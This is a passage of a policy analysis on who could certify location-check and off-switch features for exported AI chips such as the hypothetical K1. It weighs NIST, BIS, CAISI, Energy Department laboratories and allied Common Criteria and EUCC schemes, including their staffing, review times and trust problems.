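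The objection may soon matter more than it does under the Chip Security Act, which would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. A certificate for such a chip would need to cover both the risk that the owner could keep it running without permission and the risk that an outsider could stop it when the owner had permission. A stricter lock reduces the first risk but can easily increase the second, so a single overall security grade would hide the information buyers most need.

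### Commercial and other interests

Chip companies have reason to emphasise the difficulties, because a mandate would add costs, might deter foreign customers and could reveal that some of the chips they sold had been diverted. If Foster's account is accurate, Nvidia's engineers were more confident in private than its trade association was in public. But the association represents many companies, and some of them may find the work harder than Nvidia would.

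Some supporters of the features also have a financial interest in them. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab would gain customers if governments required proof of how people use AI chips. Much of the research comes from people whose funders already favour the idea. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that these mechanisms "can address AI threats" before any applicant has tested one. The Center for AI Safety campaigns for the Chip Security Act.

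These interests don't make the technical arguments wrong, and the researchers have been candid about weaknesses. But they are a small group. Petrie wrote or co-wrote all of the enclosure and off-switch designs described above, and Aarne co-wrote both the enclosure reports and CNAS's 2024 study. Ansari isn't part of the group but drew on its publications, and the taxonomy's estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development comes from CNAS.

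## Do NIST and BIS have the authority, staff and time?

Even if the K1 deserved a certificate, somebody would need the legal power to require one and the staff to check the evidence. BIS has most of the power, because export-control law lets it attach conditions to licences. In January 2026 it made a performance test by an outside laboratory one of those conditions. NIST has most of the experience, but it can't order a chipmaker to do anything.

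NIST's usual authority over security standards doesn't quite cover this job either. Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*, say the duties of NIST's computing laboratory include security standards for unclassified information in federal systems. A K1 in a Malaysian company's data centre is not part of a federal system. NIST could still write a voluntary standard for BIS to cite, and its laboratory accreditation programme can add a new field when another agency asks. None of this seems to need a new law, so staff and time are the bigger obstacles.

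### The scheme NIST already runs

The likeliest model is NIST's scheme for certifying products against FIPS 140-3, which it runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page that the agency updated in November 2026, counts more than 1,000 active certificates and more than 5,000 since the scheme began. A product goes through five steps:

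1. The manufacturer hires a private laboratory that NIST has accredited, and hands over the product and its documents.
2. The laboratory tests the product against a published set of test requirements and writes a report.
3. The laboratory pays NIST a fee, and the report waits for a reviewer.
4. The reviewer reads the report and sends comments, which the laboratory and the manufacturer must resolve.
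5. The programme issues a certificate, normally for five years.

The laboratory does the testing, and government reviewers check its evidence. For the K1, this means the government would not have to buy microscopes or hire people to use them. But reviewers who see only a report may find it hard to tell whether the laboratory's attack team made a serious effort.

Companies apply because of federal purchasing rules, but those rules don't bind the K1's buyers abroad. BIS would have to use its licensing decisions to give companies a reason to apply.

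The scheme used to be notorious for delays, but they have shrunk. Lawlor (2025), who works at the accredited laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 products on NIST's list in September 2025. The count was 196 on 22 August 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, and NIST's own figure was 181 by 30 November. Of the 172 products that NIST displayed, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer. Four of those were SK hynix storage products that had been waiting since 2025, and the list doesn't explain why. The other nine had waited less than five weeks.

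A certificate still takes much longer than that. David Hawes, who manages the programme, told a government advisory board in early 2026 that the last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The table uses the daily copies of NIST's list in sec-certs to split four more recent cases into the time before review began and the time from then until the product left the list.

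| Product | Joined the list | Days before review | Days in review and comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go software library, first version | May 2025 | 200 | 144 | 344 |
| Amazon server security component | May 2025 | 329 | 48 | 377 |
| Intel FNIC control-plane module | June 2025 | 250 | 91 | 341 |
| Go software library, second version | April 2026 | 87 | 118 | 205 |

The best comparison is between the two versions of the Go library, which supplies cryptography to programs written in Go. The second version finished about four and a half months sooner, mostly because the queue was shorter. Review and comments still took almost four months, even though the software has no physical protection to examine. But hardware doesn't have to be slower, since sec-certs shows that the Amazon component got through review in under seven weeks. A report on months of attacks against an AI chip would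 probably take longer to review than any of these.

A manufacturer also can't stop updating its product while it waits. The company behind OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, announced in October 2025 that it had submitted version 3.5.4 for validation (OpenSSL, 2025). The certificate arrived 13 months later, 19 months after the first 3.5 release, and by then it covered version 3.5.9 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). The K1's firmware would also change during a review, and a smuggler could exploit any flaw that its maker had to leave unfixed to keep the paperwork valid.

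### Fewer people, and some automation

Lawlor estimated that about 15 people worked across the whole programme in 2025. NIST has lost more than 700 positions since the start of that year. Its computing laboratory, which houses the programme, lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left. Hawes said the queue had shrunk "in spite of the loss" and would be even shorter if those people had stayed.

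NIST wants to cut the wait to days, mainly through automation. Reviewers have traditionally read hundreds of pages of documents, many in formats that a computer can't search. Under a draft guide that NIST (2026) published in April, laboratories would instead submit their evidence as structured data through a standard connection. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, describes a demonstration that they built with companies including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft. In 2025, the accredited laboratory atsec reported that a trial server was running, and its *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026) lists a conference talk on how to bring the system into use.

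Automation of this kind should help most with ordinary products. Software can check that a report is complete and its results match the requirements. Automation would help less with the K1, where the reviewer has to judge whether six months of failed attempts to extract a key mean the key is safe.

In 2024 the programme also tried a less rigorous review, issuing interim certificates valid for two years. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) described the queue as much improved by the end of that year, while Lawlor thought the measure had not significantly changed the waiting time. A lighter review may be reasonable for cryptographic software that honest customers install, but it would be a bad choice for the K1, whose owner may be hostile.

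The one-year deadline in the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act is too short for a scheme like this. The second Go version, a fast case, spent 205 days on NIST's list after its laboratory had tested it. Nobody has written the standard for governance features, so the K1's maker couldn't have a finished report ready on the day the President signed the Act. Even if it did, an average wait of 348 days would leave only 17 days to spare. Commerce could ask for an existing certificate such as the H100's, but that doesn't cover location checks. A certificate for governance features could realistically become a condition only after the first rule, when Commerce starts its yearly assessments.

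### What NIST does about chip security

NIST has hardware specialists besides the people who review FIPS reports. NIST's *Hardware Security*, last updated in September 2025, lists planned projects, several of which would be useful to someone testing a K1.

One NIST project concerns the power signals that can reveal a chip's private key. Designers can now measure this leakage accurately only after a chip is made, by recording its power use millions of times. NIST plans tools that would estimate it at each stage of design. Another project would use electron beams to try to extract data from prototype chips and then check whether countermeasures work. A third would measure the strength of techniques such as logic locking, which makes a circuit useless without the right key. NIST notes that some of these techniques lack any measure of how well they work. Designers use logic locking against piracy,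 but an off-switch for smuggled chips would rely on much the same idea.

NIST has also worked on verifying where hardware is. In 2015 it published a prototype for "trusted geolocation" in cloud computing, and a later guide showed how a company could confirm that its work was running on trusted hardware in a trusted place. The prototype helps customers check a cloud provider's servers, so it is only a starting point for checking chips whose owner may be hostile.

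NIST has held two workshops on the subject. At the 2024 event, which had 98 participants, a speaker from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA said that security measurements are meaningful only when the tester has identified the threats and the assets at stake. An Intel engineer said that the company's own teams had trouble exchanging results because they analysed threats so differently. A certifier comparing chips from several companies will have the same problem, which is a good reason for NIST to write down the K1's likely attackers before testing begins.

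In *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026) report a call at the January 2026 workshop for shared vocabularies, evidence-based models of trust and guidance on governing hardware security. They suggest pilot programmes and purchasing requirements to get companies to take part.

Export control doesn't appear in NIST's description of its hardware programme or in the published summary of the January workshop. NIST's skills overlap a good deal with what BIS would need, but NIST has applied them to counterfeiting, design theft and attacks on a chip's lawful user. Somebody would have to ask it to study cases where the lawful user is the attacker.

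### CAISI has other work

CAISI works on AI models rather than chips, though its name, which includes both AI and standards, might make it look like the obvious unit to ask. In October 2026, for instance, it partnered on a new test of the chemical risks that models pose, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes.

CAISI is also small. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its 2026 budget at $11 million. At the $240,000 per employee that the Congressional Budget Office uses for BIS, that would pay for about 45 people if CAISI spent money on nothing else. The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027, but it wants the extra money for testing commercial AI systems, analysing Chinese models and assessing the state of AI progress, not for work on chips. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill to put CAISI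 into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Any increase for CAISI may come while the rest of NIST shrinks. The House's 2027 spending plan would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, down 14% from $844 million in 2026. The hardware specialists and FIPS reviewers depend on that budget.

CAISI may also lack the independence to certify chips. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). An Associated Press investigation in November found that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White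 House office. Sceptical buyers would have little reason to trust a chip certifier that could not publish its findings and answered to the people negotiating chip sales.

### Ten more people at BIS

BIS would do most of the work under the Chip Security Act. CBO estimated in May 2026 that ten extra employees would cost an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total over 2026 to 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. Their tasks don't include testing chips, and the estimate includes no money for a laboratory.

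Suppose BIS decided to approve designs anyway and could spare three of the ten employees. If it tested chips itself, a serious attack on the K1 might take four specialists six months. That is two person-years of work, or $480,000 in pay, excluding equipment. At that rate, three employees could test three designs every two years. All ten could test five a year, but that would leave nobody to write the rule. BIS would also have to compete with chip companies to recruit people who know how to break chips.

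Relying on accredited laboratories would let the same budget cover many more designs, because the chipmaker would pay for the testing. One of the three employees might spend the whole year approving and supervising laboratories. If each report took one person three months to review, the other two could handle eight designs a year. That might well be enough for the new models, since few companies make chips powerful enough to need a licence.

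Firmware updates would reduce that number. If eight approved designs each had four updates a year, and BIS spent a week on every update, the reviewers would lose 32 weeks and have time for only five or six new designs. The load would grow with each design they approved. Although these workload figures are guesses, the details matter little to the conclusion that ten employees could supervise a certification scheme but could not do the certifying themselves.

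BIS could hand the review to NIST as well and check only that a valid certificate exists, which might take BIS a few hours per design. NIST's reviewers would then do the work, and NIST could fund it through fees, since it already charges laboratories before a review starts. The 2018 export-control law forbids BIS to charge for considering licence applications or other requests under its rules, so BIS would probably need money from Congress for every extra reviewer. The $450 million that the administration has requested for BIS in 2027 would make that easier, since ten people cost about half of one per cent of it.

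### Who else could attack a chip?

The National Security Agency (NSA) probably knows more than any other American body about how a government would attack the K1. It also runs the National Information Assurance Partnership, the US branch of Common Criteria, in which private laboratories evaluate commercial products for use in national security systems. The partnership could publish the protection profile that exported AI chips lack, but its usual profiles assume a fairly unskilled attacker, so it would have to change its normal approach. Foreign buyers might also object to a chip feature approved by the NSA, given what happened to the Clipper chip. The agency would be more useful advising on how strong the protection should be while another body issued the certificate.

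The Energy Department's laboratories are better suited to the attack itself. Sandia National Laboratories makes microelectronics for nuclear weapons and has developed seals that let nuclear inspectors detect tampering, which is close to what the K1's housing has to do. The laboratories can work for other agencies, but those agencies normally pay the full cost, so having the laboratories examine every product would be expensive. They might also have to classify some of what they found. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act already requires Commerce to consult the department, so BIS could easily ask for the laboratories' help.

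CNAS wanted CISA to organise red teams and bug bounties. CISA has long experience of collecting reports of software flaws and getting companies to fix them, and a public prize for breaking AI chips would fit that work. But it has no comparable record of taking chips apart, and it lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. A bounty also can't be relied on to find flaws by a set date. It might reveal a serious flaw in the K1 in its first week or only after BIS had licensed all 5,000 chips.

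That leaves private laboratories to do most of the testing. By Lawlor's count, they were already testing 243 products from about 100 companies in September 2025, in addition to those waiting at NIST. Much of that work checks software against a fixed list of requirements. Fewer laboratories could mount a long physical attack on an AI chip, and the chip's maker would be paying them. BIS or NIST could address part of this problem by having an Energy Department laboratory repeat one test in eight, chosen after the private laboratory had reported. At eight designs a year, that would mean one expensive test annually, and every private laboratory would know that its work might be checked.

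CNAS's 2024 plan also had a role for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body that Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022. In August 2025 Commerce dismantled the arrangement CNAS had in mind, taking back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that ran the centre. It also made NIST responsible for the centre's work, so anyone who wants to revive that part of the plan would have to start with NIST. NIST's June 2026 budget presentation has no line for the centre, although the original money came from a separate fund.

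### Would enforcement cost NIST its trust?

One argument against giving NIST the job is that companies help it write voluntary standards because it can't punish them. The 2024 workshop offers some support for this. Adam Golodner, an adviser to the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked there for a flexible NIST framework on hardware security, partly because the agency is accepted worldwide. Two years later the association opposed the Chip Security Act. Intel's engineer might also have been less frank about his company's methods if BIS could have used his answer against an export licence.

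The usual reply is that NIST already passes and fails products. Companies keep applying for FIPS certificates, even though those that can't get one lose federal customers. NIST's list for 30 November includes products from Alibaba and from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker that BIS blacklisted in 2019. If a company under American sanctions still wants NIST's certificate, the agency's reputation can evidently survive a connection with a department that enforces export controls.

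A FIPS certificate helps the company that applies for it and the customer that buys the product, whereas a K1 certificate would help a government monitor that customer. A Malaysian operator would have little reason to welcome this, even if the testing were fair, and other governments might wonder whether NIST's ordinary standards also serve American export policy.

NIST has lost trust in this way before. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a method for generating random numbers that NIST had made a standard. NIST withdrew the method, but cryptographers remained suspicious of its work for years. The damage came from a hidden purpose in a standard that looked neutral. A standard for export features would carry less of that risk if it were published openly and required only to obtain a particular licence.

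The argument about trust is therefore much stronger against giving NIST some jobs than others. NIST could write the standard, accredit laboratories and certify the K1's design, which is almost exactly what it does for cryptography now. If it also ran the location servers, kept the list of who owned each chip or reported suspicious owners to investigators, companies would have good reason to treat it as part of BIS. Keeping those tasks at BIS would prevent most of the loss of trust, though both agencies answer to the same Commerce Secretary, who could press NIST to approve a chip that the White House wanted to sell.

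## What part could allied agencies play?

NIST and BIS both answer to the Commerce Secretary, so a foreign buyer may doubt a certificate from either of them. A certificate from an allied agency might be more convincing, and some allies have useful experience. European governments have certified smart-card chips against physical attack for decades. Canada already helps NIST run the FIPS 140-3 programme, so a certificate for the K1's key store would come from two governments.

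### Coordination, but no foreign certifier

In January 2024 CNAS asked the State and Commerce Departments to coordinate with allies on policies and standards for governance features. It named Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan because of their positions in the supply chain for advanced chips. Because so few countries matter in that supply chain, an agreement among them could put the features into every leading AI chip. CNAS also suggested working with the United Kingdom and the European Union on broader AI agreements, such as one on reporting how much computing power developers use.

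CNAS evidently picked the first four for what they make rather than for how well they can test chips, and it gave none of their agencies a specific job. Like the CNAS proposal, two later ones name no foreign agency that would test or certify a chip. CSIS wants NIST to review whether the features are feasible before Congress requires them, and to validate solutions with industry and allies. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga treats other countries mainly as buyers. He lists Poland and Turkey among those that might receive more secure chips, although both have agencies that issue security certificates themselves.

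Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, called for international cooperation on licensing AI chips but also did not name a certifier. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton does name an agency, but for a broader task than certifying chips. He wants the British government to lead on checking claims about AI through its AI Security Institute, which would join existing projects before starting its own. The writer runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology, and acknowledges the commercial interest.

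The institute could be a natural partner for NIST's AI centre, which H.R. 9363 would allow to work with similar centres abroad. But both specialise in AI models, so they would need to bring in people who know how to attack hardware. The UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) promises to strengthen British chip expertise and work with trusted partners, which might eventually help.

### Which countries can issue a certificate?

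Governments already accept each other's security evaluations through Common Criteria. Its *Members of the CCRA* lists 36 countries in the recognition arrangement. Eighteen issue certificates and accept those of other members, while the rest only accept them. The table shows the countries that matter most here.

| Place | National body | Role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National Information Assurance Partnership | Issues and accepts |
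| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Issues and accepts |
| France | National cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) | Issues and accepts |
| Netherlands | Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure | Issues and accepts |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Issues and accepts |
| South Korea | IT Security Certification Center | Issues and accepts |
| Malaysia | CyberSecurity Malaysia | Issues and accepts |
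| Qatar | National Cyber Security Agency | Issues and accepts |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre | Accepts only |
| Taiwan, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | — | Not members |

The American member is part of the Defense Department, not NIST. If NIST certified governance features under its own new scheme, this arrangement would not require other countries to recognise the result.

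Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found limited demand and decided that running a scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. It also thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole. Britain could still help write a protection profile for AI chips, but it would have to rebuild a certification scheme before certifying a K1.

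Malaysia's place on the list is more useful, because CyberSecurity Malaysia could in principle certify the K1s bound for the Malaysian operator. That might reassure local customers, but BIS would probably worry that the agency had a reason to be lenient, since its government is eager to attract data centres.

The arrangement also limits how rigorous an evaluation members must recognise. Since 2014, they have promised to recognise certificates only up to EAL2, or EAL4 if the product meets a protection profile that the members developed together. A standard EAL2 evaluation assumes an attacker with only basic skills and resources. If a German laboratory tested the K1 to the much more demanding AVA_VAN.5, other members would have to recognise only the EAL2 part, not the physical attack testing that BIS needs most.

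One jointly developed profile could still help. It covers dedicated security components, the small parts of a device that protect keys and other secrets. A technical community published the first version in 2020 and released drafts of a second in 2024. The K1's key store might qualify, but the profile wasn't written with owners who want to sell their chips in China in mind.

### Europe's stricter scheme

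The European Union has replaced its members' separate Common Criteria schemes with a single scheme, EUCC. National schemes in the EU have issued no new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*. Government agencies such as the BSI still have important roles, but private companies can also become certifiers. atsec's certification business is approved to certify up to AVA_VAN.4.

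The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules and doesn't let companies certify themselves. A "substantial" certificate covers AVA_VAN level 1 or 2, and a "high" certificate covers level 3, 4 or 5. "High" alone could therefore mean resistance to attackers of quite different abilities, but the product's official label must also give the exact AVA_VAN level.

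A chip can reach AVA_VAN.4 or 5 if it belongs to a technical domain with agreed methods of attack or meets a listed protection profile that includes the level. In exceptional cases, a national authority can instead approve a special method. One existing domain covers smart cards and similar devices, and the other covers equipment inside protective boxes, such as payment terminals. The K1's key store might fit the first domain, but the whole chip fits neither well.

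The exception applies only if a suitable domain or profile is unlikely to join the official lists in the foreseeable future. If governments announced that they were writing a profile for AI chips, the K1's maker might lose access to the exception and have to wait for them to finish.

EUCC has a good method for keeping certifiers competent. Any body that issues "high"-level certificates must be assessed by its peers at least every five years, normally in person. The assessors also examine laboratories that work in a technical domain and interview their evaluators about particular attacks. BIS's January 2026 rule has no comparable requirement for the laboratories that test chips bound for China.

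EUCC certificates issued by private companies do not automatically count outside the EU. In Sweden, the defence procurement agency FMV must license the private certifier and oversee each certificate before that certificate can qualify under the international arrangement. For American certificates to count under EUCC, the United States would need an agreement with the EU and a public authority that is independent of the bodies it supervises and can investigate and punish them.

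### A K1 for Abu Dhabi

Suppose the K1's maker designs it in California and has it manufactured in Taiwan. A German laboratory tests its security by attacking it, and a German certification body issues an EUCC certificate at the "high" level. An operator in Abu Dhabi then orders 5,000 units.

The German certifier could be the first to refuse a certificate. The maker must give the certifier and the laboratory all the evidence they need, including source code where necessary. A maker that would not reveal how the K1 protects its key could not expect to be certified.

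Taiwan is outside the recognition arrangement, but its government would not have to accept the certificate, so access to the factory matters more. If the K1 receives its private key there, the evaluators may need to check that nobody can keep a copy. If the manufacturer refused them entry, the certifier would have to exclude the factory from the certificate or decline to issue it.

The US National Information Assurance Partnership would have to recognise the evaluation up to the arrangement's limit, but that recognition would not approve an export. The partnership accepts European evaluations fairly routinely. Of more than 238 evaluations that atsec completed under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes, 52 led to products on the partnership's list.

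BIS could ignore the certificate. Its January 2026 rule accepts only American laboratories, so if BIS applied the same conditions here, it would have to reject the German one. The maker would then have to pay for a second round of tests.

The United Arab Emirates is outside the arrangement, so it could demand its own evaluation. It could also accept the certificate and still bar American inspectors or a location server from its territory. If the operator were in Qatar, the national agency would have to recognise the evaluation up to the usual limit, but that would not oblige Qatar to admit inspectors.

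The operator might accept everything except the continuing checks. Its customers could object to them, or it could find a supplier whose chips don't require them.

Suppose someone finds a way to copy K1 keys two years after the sale, which would expose another gap. The maker must analyse the flaw and, if it probably affects the certificate, send a report to the certifier or the national authority. If the flaw is serious and nobody can fix it, the certifier must withdraw the certificate. European authorities share information about the impact, and the EU's cybersecurity agency publishes the certificate's status.

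BIS has no role in this process. It might learn of the withdrawal from a public website, at the same time as smugglers. The certificate could also stay valid if the attack required more skill or money than the certified level assumes, even if a smuggler could carry it out. BIS would need the maker to report such flaws to it directly, as Burga proposed for his own certificate.

### Would buyers trust it more?

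China's questioning of Nvidia in 2025 shows why another government's opinion might be valuable. In July, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. CSIS says the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or let someone disable them remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips contained backdoors.

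About a week later, a senior American official said the government was discussing software or physical changes that would make chips easier to track, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The official was describing possible changes, which is compatible with Nvidia's statement about an existing chip. But a buyer who heard both statements could reasonably want someone other than Nvidia or the US government to examine the hardware.

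Transformer reports that Nvidia sees fears about back doors and tracking as one problem, a lack of trust among foreign customers that could reduce its sales. Separating the two fears would help. An evaluator could read the firmware and record what the K1 sends, which would test the Center for AI Safety's claim that a ping-based check exposes none of a customer's models or data.

Showing that the rest of the chip has no hidden function would be far harder. An EUCC certificate or its report must state whether it covers the whole product or only part of it. A German certificate for the location feature would be good evidence about that feature, but little evidence of whether there is an off-switch elsewhere on the chip.

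Allied certification would also do less to reassure buyers who object to American control than buyers who fear secret features. CSIS mentions that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter, partly over concerns about control through its software. Cost and a wish for independence also played a part, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it does show that close partners may worry about features that nobody has hidden.

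In its June 2026 proposal for a second Chips Act, the European Commission similarly warned of dependence on "components that others may restrict or condition". A K1 with an American operating licence would fit that description even if every European agency had approved it.

China would probably be even harder to persuade. It does not belong to the recognition arrangement, and it has little reason to treat a certificate from an American ally as neutral. The buyers most likely to change their minds are companies in places like Malaysia and the Gulf that want American chips but also an independent account of what the chips do.

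### Keeping location data at home

Some countries have data-localisation laws, which require certain data to stay within their borders. These laws mostly cover personal information or data that a government considers important to national security. A location check carries no customer data, so it should raise few problems under rules about personal information, though an audit that lists the people renting the chips would raise more.

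China's Data Security Law is a bigger obstacle. It forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If a Shanghai company bought K1s under the January 2026 rule, the Chinese government might argue that regular reports to BIS needed such approval. The company could then have to choose between breaking Chinese law and losing access to American chips.

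Allied or local agencies could reduce this problem elsewhere. Ping-based checks need nearby servers anyway, so Malaysia could let a local body run one, keep the detailed records and tell BIS only which chips had failed. But BIS would have to trust that body or be able to inspect its server and records.

### Why Washington might keep the work at home

Sharing the work with allies would ease the staff shortage at NIST, which has lost many of its specialists. Europe has laboratories that regularly test smart cards by attacking them. But foreign agencies have limits too, as Britain's withdrawal shows, and they would be taking on work meant mainly to enforce another country's rules.

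Secrecy is a more serious problem. A good attack team would learn how the K1 protects its key and, if the attack succeeded, how to steal the key. The European Commission's regulation requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets, but some national certifiers belong to intelligence agencies. Spain's is part of its National Intelligence Centre, and Canada's is part of the agency that intercepts foreign communications. American officials may not want even friendly services to know how to defeat an export-control feature. Sending the design documents abroad can also count as an export under American law, even if no chip leaves the country.

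The National Security Agency runs the American scheme, so a European buyer could object to American testing for the same reason that an American official objected to European testing. Asking for trust would not remove the problem, but the two sides could limit it by giving the evaluators' detailed attack methods to only a few people in each government and sharing the general results more widely.

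Governments may also disagree about who the attacker is. The US might assume that an operator in Abu Dhabi could secretly work for a Chinese military laboratory, while Germany might assume an ordinary business with a reputation to protect. Both could run competent evaluations and reach opposite conclusions about the K1. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises buyers judging a product's risk to consider factors beyond its certificate, such as the supplier's reputation and country of origin.

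This disagreement needn't prevent joint testing. The laboratory could report its scores for how hard each attack is to discover and to repeat, and BIS and the BSI could apply different pass marks to the same evidence. They would have to agree on the tests, but not on whether a particular buyer was likely to be hostile.

American control over licensing would be harder to share. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a version of the MATCH Act, shows how Congress might treat allies that disagree. Allies that supply chipmaking equipment would have 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, to adopt controls with the same practical effect as America's. If they didn't, Commerce would have to extend American controls to their exports. An ally that helped write a chip standard might reasonably fear that Washington would overrule it even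 after consulting it.

A European laboratory has little reason to train people and buy equipment for testing exported AI chips while BIS's only testing rule for such chips requires an American laboratory. BIS could make the work more attractive by stating in advance which foreign laboratories it would accept and what benefit a successful test would bring. It could still refuse a particular buyer.
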